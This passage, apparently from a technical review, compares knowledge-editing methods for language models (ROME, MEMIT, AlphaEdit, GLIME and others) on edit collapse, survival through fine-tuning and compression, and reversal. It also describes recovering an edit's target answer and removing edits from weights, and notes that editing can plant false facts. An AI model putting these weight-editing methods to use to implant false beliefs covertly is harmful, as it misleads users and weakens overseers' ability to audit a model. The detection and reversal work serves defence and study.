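|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
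| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models score close to 50%, which a broken model would get by chance. GPT-J's recovery to 97.8% at 10,000 edits is suspicious. To reach that score, at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 edits must pass, but only about half of them passed at the 5,000-edit mark. Later edits to other facts are unlikely to have restored the rest. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

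General abilities declined too. LLaMA3-8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. The edited models' writing was already incoherent after 2,000 edits, when preference scores were still near 99%. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

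The method also failed on two newer models after 2,000 edits, scoring 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden vector, which may distort the edit. Phi-3's result is weaker evidence about editing because the unedited model already scored 46.4%, which is close to guessing between the true and false answers and far above the 8% to 22% of the models in the table.

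Other studies used different protocols. Liu and colleagues edited one fact per step through all of CounterFact and zsRE. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) also edited one fact at a time, and scored the same models with both teacher forcing and free generation. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) also tested general ability with MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects. All the scores below are for AlphaEdit on the edited prompts.

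| Source | Model | Edits | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Hariharan | LLaMA3-8B | 2,000 CounterFact, batches of 100 | Preference | 99.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | 20,877 CounterFact, one at a time | Preference | 66.3% |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 743 zsRE, one at a time | Teacher forcing | 88.2% |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The same edits | Free answer, text matching | 53.8% |
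| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A full zsRE test set | Free answer, judged by a model | 69.5% |
| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 CounterFact | Edit success | 100% |

Much of the variation in results comes from differences in the number of edits and the test used. Batching also matters because an editor that solves for 100 facts together can account for overlaps between them and needs only 20 updates to make 2,000 edits.

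The model that scored 100% in Anand's test had lost much of its general ability. Its MMLU score had fallen from 62.8% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MEMIT damaged Mistral-7B in the same way, but Qwen still scored 60.5% on MMLU after MEMIT edits. Liu and colleagues, however, found that AlphaEdit still scored 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B after 19,086 zsRE edits, with no loss on unrelated questions. Anand estimated the key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection. The two tests also used different facts and perhaps different code.

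Differences like these may also explain conflicting results for ROME. In Singh's test on GPT-2 XL, none of ROME's earlier edits survived by edit 25, and the same collapse occurred in GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues found that ROME lasted for at least 100 edits in the same two models, but they used the preference test, while Singh generally looks for the answer in the model's output. MEMIT retained every edit in Singh's GPT-J test. Singh concludes from this that weight editing isn't inherently unstable, but doesn't give the number of edits. In Li and Chu's test, MEMIT's weights barely grew over the first 100 edits but had grown enormously by edit 500, so a short run could easily miss the failure.

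### Judging evidence

An edited model may have to combine what it has learned with documents from a search. Anand tested whether editing affects how a model weighs the two. The test used 174 facts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned well and that shared no subject with the edits. Each prompt contained a passage that agreed with the model's answer, reported a genuine change, made a plain false claim, or backed a false claim with unsupported authority. Anand measured the margin between the passage's alternative and the model's learned answer.

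In an unedited model, this margin varies widely between facts. After 1,000 edits with a cautious version of LoRA, the spread of the margins under plain false claims had shrunk by 36%, but the MMLU score was still 62.75%. Such a change may not show up in the average margin, because increases for some facts cancel decreases for others.

A smaller spread isn't necessarily harmful, so Anand also checked whether large margins still went with correct decisions. Anand sorted the decisions by the size of the margin, computed the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and averaged these rates. The average rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits, but only by 0.005 after random changes of the same size to the weights. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. MEMIT raised the average by almost as much, 0.102, although it made the model more inclined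 to believe passages and LoRA made it less inclined.

General damage doesn't seem to explain this effect. Random changes that cut the MMLU score to 37.3% raised the average error by only 0.088. The LoRA model was damaged, though, as its perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0. The effect probably isn't just a result of training on false statements, because it also appeared with zsRE edits, whose answers are true. However, that test had only 66 facts. In Mistral-7B, the size of the effect varied threefold when the same 1,000 edits were applied in different orders.

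Anand then looked for the layer responsible. MEMIT had changed five matrices, so he saved the changes and applied them to the original model in different combinations. With all five, the spread fell to 0.62 of its original size. With any one alone, it stayed between 0.97 and 1.03, so testing each layer separately would have suggested that none of them mattered. With any one left out, the spread was 0.79 to 0.85, which means that omitting a single layer's change undid about half of the effect.

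In a full retrieval test, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and to 47.1% after editing with LoRA. The test was harsher than ordinary use because every question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document. Still, the result suggests a problem with editing some facts and looking up the rest, because the edits may make the model worse at using retrieved documents.

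### Fixing the length of new values

Liu and colleagues break the feedback loop with one extra line of code. They measure the typical length τ of new values in the original model, and rescale every later value to that length:

v_new ← τ v_new / ‖v_new‖.

The direction stays the same. In the equation for ‖W‖², the new value's contribution is now constant, while the old value's contribution still grows with W. Once the old values are longer than τ, further edits reduce ‖W‖.

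In LLaMA3-8B, this norm anchoring delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without anchoring, but with it had not collapsed by the end of CounterFact, after almost 21,000 edits. By then, anchored AlphaEdit scored 98.0% on the edited prompts, 82.7% on paraphrases and 60.4% on neighbouring facts, compared with 66.3%, 58.8% and 50.0% without anchoring. The improvement was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where anchoring slightly lowered the paraphrase score, from 58.4% to 55.1%.

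The headline 72% gain is less informative because it compares each editor with and without anchoring at the point where the unanchored version had collapsed. The neighbourhood score had also fallen from 89.8% before editing, so anchoring doesn't stop edits from affecting neighbouring facts. MEMIT still collapses with anchored values, so growing values can't be the only cause of collapse. Anchoring seems to have little downside, since single edits worked about as well with it as without it.

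### Rehearsing old edits and ordinary behaviour

Jung and colleagues' method, GLIME, fine-tunes MLP weights in five layers with a loss that has three parts:

−log p(new answer) − log σ(log p(better reply) − log p(worse reply)) + 0.1 × (loss on three earlier edits).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The middle part uses pairs of replies to unrelated requests and is meant to preserve the model's general behaviour. GLIME also stores up to 256 directions from past updates in a matrix B and replaces each gradient G with G(I − BBᵀ). If an old key k lies entirely within the span of those directions, the new update doesn't change the output for k, much as AlphaEdit's projection protects the outputs for its sampled keys. With thousands of edits, 256 directions can't cover every key, which may be why GLIME also needs to rehearse old edits.

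After 1,000 MQuAKE edits with GLIME, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer in free generation 83.0% of the time, and 80.0% of the time on reworded prompts. With AlphaEdit, the rates were 60.4% and 51.4%. On multi-step questions, GLIME reached 18.4% and AlphaEdit 7.9%. GLIME's lead was smaller on zsRE, at 67.0% against 53.8%, and it did worse on some locality tests. In a run of 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's held up much better.

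Removing rehearsal lowered reliability from 83.0% to 65.7%. Removing the preference part hardly changed reliability, but accuracy on four-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have systematically chosen wrong options or not chosen any option. Jung and colleagues credit the preference part with helping the model apply new facts, but part of the benefit may come from preserving the model's ability to answer such questions in the right format.

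### Choosing layers for each edit

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, train networks to compute the updates, as MEND does, but add one that uses the gradients for a fact to rank the layers and select the best ones to change. Its reward is the editing result with the selected layers minus the result with all layers, so it learns to leave out layers whose changes make the result worse. HiEdit changes half as many layers per edit as RLEdit, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning over a whole sequence of edits, and improves on its results by 8.48% on average.

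Wang and colleagues assume that different facts are stored in different layers. The evidence on causal tracing is a reason to be cautious about this assumption, but HiEdit could work even if it is false, because changing fewer matrices per edit leaves fewer places where two edits can interfere.

### Training in a different order

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never came back. Standard training instead goes through all the examples several times in small batches.

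The example with two overlapping keys shows why the order matters. After one pass, the first fact's output was −0.44 and the model gave the wrong answer. Repeating the same two steps, with the same keys and update rule, raises that output to +0.08 after the second pass, +0.41 after the third and +0.97 after the tenth, while the second fact's output stays at −1. The weights approach (1, −3), which satisfies both edits.

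Order doesn't solve everything, since LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method built on this argument, kept almost no locality in KLOD's comparison. Repeated passes also require all the facts to be available at once. If corrections arrive one by one, an editor has to keep the old ones and train on them again, as GLIME does with its three rehearsed edits.

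## Does an edit survive further training, and can it be undone?

Developers often train a model further after editing it, to prepare it for a task or to make it follow instructions. This training can erase edits, just as later edits can, even when the training text is unrelated to the edited facts. That is a problem if the edit corrected an error, but it may help remove a false fact that an attacker planted.

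### Fine-tuning an edited model

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, 2026) used MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND to install 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained the models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. This training changed either all the weights or only small additions to them, using LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the length and direction of the weights separately. The table shows success on zsRE for 1,000 edits, before and after training on the commonsense questions.

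| Model | Editor | Before training | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Across all the zsRE runs with these two editors, full fine-tuning cut success by an average of 38%, and LoRA and DoRA cut it by about 30%. But full fine-tuning erased most edits in Llama2 and almost none in GPT-J. AlphaEdit's 24.7% in GPT-2 XL probably means that hardly any edits survived, because the unedited model already gets 22.2% of zsRE right.

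Losses were usually smaller on CounterFact, where the preference test is easier to pass. They were larger after training on HotpotQA than after training on the commonsense questions. For 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, success after DoRA training was 75.6% with HotpotQA and 89.9% with the commonsense questions.

Cheng and colleagues also report the share of successful edits that became unsuccessful. Their highest figure is 25.3%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J after LoRA training. But success in that run fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, a larger drop than losing 25.3% of the successful edits would cause. After DoRA training, success fell to 23.6%, yet the reported share of lost edits is zero. The two measures may treat partly correct answers differently, but the mismatch looks like an error, and the success rates are probably more reliable.

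### Did AlphaEdit's edits fade faster?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to erase than MEMIT's, but their results show this only in some settings. The difference is clearest in Llama2 with 100 edits, where LoRA training lowered MEMIT's score by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT started at only 51.4%, and both editors ended near 50%. In GPT-J, both dropped by 14.6 points.

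Their explanation is that AlphaEdit writes in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, and that later training can overwrite the edit without a penalty because its loss doesn't depend on those directions. However, the gradient along such directions would be zero, so plain gradient descent wouldn't change the weights along them. The explanation therefore also has to assume that LoRA or Adam, which don't take plain gradient steps, can change them.

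AlphaEdit may also be vulnerable to further training because it relies on a small part of the key. Suppose the edited key has a component of only 0.10 in the directions where AlphaEdit can write. If training changes the earlier layers so that this component falls to 0.07, the edited layer produces only 70% of the intended change.

### Failed edits that begin to work

Some edits failed at first and started to work after the unrelated training. One was meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. In GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised MEMIT's overall success by 3.4 points.

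Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can conflict. One edit may raise the probability of "English" while another lowers it as a side effect of promoting "Russian". If training erases the second edit, the first can take effect. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the conflicting edits. The new answers in their examples are common words, and a model might drift towards those anyway.

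### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Further training can also make a model forget facts from pretraining, so the losses above don't show that edited facts are unusually fragile. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the two kinds of fact. They edited 50 CounterFact facts and tracked 100 others the model had learned in pretraining. They removed training text that shared important words with either group, and stopped training at a fixed loss or accuracy. A fact counted as retained if its answer was the model's first choice, ignoring words like "the".

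These are the results for Llama3-8B after training on instructions and replies. MALMEN, like MEND, trains a second network to compute its edits.

| Editor | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

For ROME, the gap between edited and pretrained facts is wider than it looks. All the edits worked at first, and further training erased more than 60% of them. Accuracy on the pretrained facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when Wen and Zhang applied the edit, and training lowered it almost no further.

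When GPT-2 XL was trained further, pretrained facts lasted better than edited ones, even though the edited answers started with probabilities above 99% and the pretrained answers at around 60%. One ROME edit changed the model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple. The table shows the probabilities as the model trained on ordinary web text, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

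| Stage | Apple | Most probable other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Below 0.107 | Microsoft, 0.258 |
| After the edit | 0.992 | Nokia, 0.004 |
| 0.4 epochs | 0.297 | Intel, 0.179 |
| 0.8 epochs | 0.126 | Intel, 0.183 |
| 1.2 epochs | 0.049 | Intel, 0.170 |

The edit faded, but the original answer didn't return. At 1.2 epochs "Apple" was still among the three most probable tokens and "Microsoft" was not, so the margin was still positive. This edit would count as retained under the preference test, although the model would answer "Intel". Wen and Zhang found more generally that when a model lost an edit, it usually gave another answer of the same kind.

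Whether an edit survives also depends on the type of training. ROME's edits held up poorly in GPT-2 XL after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but they held up better than edits made by other methods after training on CounterFact-style statements. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the format of its prompt, and that training in the same format preserves the edit.

### Does it help to leave the edited layer out of training?

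Wen and Zhang suggest two reasons why edited facts are fragile. During pretraining, a model learns a fact from many different sentences and probably stores it across many layers, whereas an editor often uses one wording and changes one layer.

They tested the first reason in GPT-2 XL by editing layer 10 and then training only five neighbouring layers at a time. Retention of edited facts was lowest when the five layers were centred on layer 10, and higher when the centre was further away. In another test, they edited layer 1 and trained only the layers after a chosen point. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. The choice of layers made little difference to pretrained facts.

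This supports the idea that these edits are concentrated in one place. It doesn't test the effect of wording, which would require comparing edits to the same layer made with one wording and with many. Leaving layers out of training also means the model needs more training to reach the same loss, and with many edits there may be few layers left to train.

Edits can fail even when the edited layers are frozen during further training. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the other layers of Llama2, success for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact fell from 100% to 60.3%. Changes to earlier layers alter the key that reaches the edited matrix, and changes to later layers alter how the model uses the matrix's output. Wen and Zhang got their best result with no changes to the earlier layers and most of the later layers also unchanged.

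Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training only some layers erases more edits than training all of them. For this comparison, they give Llama2 a success rate of 90.6% after training all layers, but their main results give 56.9%. The 90.6% matches, to two decimal places, the main result for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, so it may be a copying error. If it is, training only the edited layers (57.8%) erased about as many edits as training all of them.

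### Pruning and quantisation

Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. There is little evidence on how edits survive compression. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested MEMIT, LoRA and fine-tuning edits, mainly in Llama-3 8B with zsRE, but not ROME or AlphaEdit.

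Edit success fell as compression increased, most steeply between 4 and 2 bits per weight. It also depended on the compression method and on whether the model was edited or compressed first. With MEMIT and a 4-bit method called AWQ, success was about 92% or 93% in either order. With Wanda, a pruning method that here removed a quarter of the weights, it was 95% in the better order and 71% in the worse one. Pruning before editing was generally better, so the 71% probably comes from editing first.

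With GPTQ, another 4-bit method, editing before compressing worked better. Even then, the success rate was about 84% for MEMIT, 79% for fine-tuning and 58% for LoRA. MMLU scores barely differed between the two orders, so you couldn't tell from a general exam that compression had removed an edit.

### The trace of a rank-one update

Anyone who has kept the column and row that make up a ROME update can undo it by subtracting their product from the edited matrix, which recovers the old weights apart from rounding. Undoing an edit is harder when somebody else made it and the old weights are unavailable.

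Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, look for the edit in the matrix's singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W′ = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + ...

The a's are at right angles to one another, as are the b's, and the sizes σ run from largest to smallest. Suppose a matrix has pieces of size 5, 3 and 1, and an edit adds a piece of size 20 at right angles to all of them. The edit is now the first piece, and deleting it restores the old matrix exactly. If the edit had size 4, it would be the second piece, and deleting the first two pieces would also remove the original piece of size 5.

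In GPT-2 XL, the first piece was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77 for the first piece and 0.45 for the second. In Llama3 the edit was spread over several pieces, none with an average similarity above 0.37.

ROME leaves another trace in the two GPT models. More than 80% of the update's rows point the same way, so the rows of the edited matrix become more alike. In GPT-2 XL, their average similarity rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, which makes the edited layer easy to find. In Llama3, about half the rows point one way and half the other, and row similarity doesn't reveal the edited layer.

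### Inferring the new answer

Youssef and colleagues also recover the edit's new answer from the edited matrix, without knowing the prompt. Their method, EditScope, works as follows.

1. Make 600 edits with known answers, and save the edited matrix from each.
2. Give the model five fixed, meaningless tokens as its input, and insert one of the saved matrices.
3. Train another part of the model to output that edit's new answer. Repeat this for all the matrices, leaving the matrices themselves unchanged.
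4. Insert a matrix with an unknown edit and read off the answer.

For ROME edits, EditScope correctly identified the new answer in 99.4% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 97.6% in GPT-J, 96.5% in Llama3-8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. For relations absent from its training data, accuracy fell to 91.2% in Llama3-8B and 87.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. EditScope also worked for MEND edits and, less consistently, for MEMIT edits, but its accuracy was below 3% for AlphaEdit edits.

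EditScope needs training edits made with a similar editor. These edits also seem to start from the unedited model, so someone with only the edited weights would need another source of examples. The reversal method doesn't have this limitation.

### Removing an edit without the old weights

Youssef and colleagues reverse an edit by deleting the largest components of the edited matrix. They tested this on 310 ROME edits. The table shows how often the model's next token matched the unedited model's, and how often the new answer was still the top prediction. The last two columns give the KL divergence from the unedited model's predictions on these prompts.

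| Model | Pieces deleted | Original output restored | New answer remains | KL before | KL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.62 |

Removing the new answer is easier than restoring the old one. In Llama3, the new answer disappeared in 93.5% of cases, but in about one case in seven the model then gave a third answer. These results use the numbers of deleted pieces that worked best on the same edits. A defender couldn't choose the numbers this way, though for ROME the results hardly change between 10 and 15 pieces.

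AlphaEdit's edits are much harder to isolate. The best result in Llama3 was 64%, after deleting 2,162 pieces, which is more than half of each edited matrix. On six general language tests, Llama3 did about as well after its ROME edits were reversed as it did with the edits in place. This comparison doesn't show that the reversal repaired any damage from the edits.

### Is the original fact still there?

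These successful reversals suggest that the original fact is often recoverable after an edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this with a single mask that sets the same positions to zero in every edited matrix. They trained the mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and keeping predictions close to the original model's.

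On 1,700 held-out edits, the mask restored the original preference in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the editor (ROME or MEMIT). The model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, deleting 10% of the matrix restored the preference in 82% of cases and the top answer in 77%. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on the masked weights.

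They conclude that edits suppress the original fact by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal. The recovery on unseen facts is good evidence for suppression, since the mask can't have memorised their answers. But those facts came from the same ten relations as the training edits, and recovery was incomplete. A suppressed fact also may not return as the edit wears off. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, ordinary training weakened the new answer without bringing back the old one.

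The mask can itself damage the model. In LLaMA-3.2, MEMIT raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further, to 12.5, even though it restored many of the original answers. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask reduced it to 25.7.

### Editing back to the original answer

Someone who knows which fact was edited can simply edit it again, with the original answer as the target. For ROME, we can work out what this does to the weights. Let r be the row part of the update, scaled so that rk* = 1. If the first edit writes the value v₁ and the second writes v₂, then

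W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk*)r,

W″ = W′ + (v₂ − v₁)r = W + (v₂ − Wk*)r.

If both edits use the same key, the value v₁ cancels, so editing back is equivalent to a single edit of the untouched model that installs the answer it already preferred. This restores the old weights only if v₂ equals the old value Wk*. Nothing steers ROME's search toward that value, because the search targets a much higher probability than the unedited model usually gives a correct answer.

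Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tried this on 1,000 CounterFact records, restoring the model after each cycle. The table shows how often the original answer was more probable than the false one after they edited the fact back. They could run FT-L, which is unconstrained fine-tuning of one layer, on only 859 records.

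| Editor and model | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours after first edit | Neighbours after editing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.9 | 96.1 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9 | 97.9 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 98.9 | 96.2 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 100.0 | 99.5 | 10.2 | 99.3 |

Editing back almost always made the model prefer the true answer again, but this doesn't mean it restored the original model. GPT-2 XL prefers the true answer in only about 78% of CounterFact records before any editing, so a score of 99.9% is well above the original rate. Caddeo and colleagues also conclude that editing back doesn't fully undo an edit, although they describe the result as functionally equivalent to the original model.

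The neighbourhood score for FT-L is a clearer example. It overshoots the score of unedited GPT-J, which is about 83%. Neighbourhood prompts share the original answer, so a model that gives that answer too readily will score close to 100%. FT-L probably spread the false answer to the neighbours in the first edit and the true one in the second. Median perplexity was 2% above its original level after the first edit and 8% above it after the second, so the model as a whole had moved further from the original.

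With ROME and MEMIT, median perplexity barely changed, but ROME made each model collapse in four of the 1,000 cases, and editing back didn't repair them. The subjects in those cases were "Chicago", "Arthur", "Moscow" and "Bay". For "Arthur", average perplexity across the two models rose from about 28,000 after the edit to nearly 18 million after editing back. Each subject was a single word at the start of its prompt, so the mismatched keys in ROME's original code are a likelier cause than the one Caddeo and colleagues suspect, that facts about locations and twin cities are unusually unstable.
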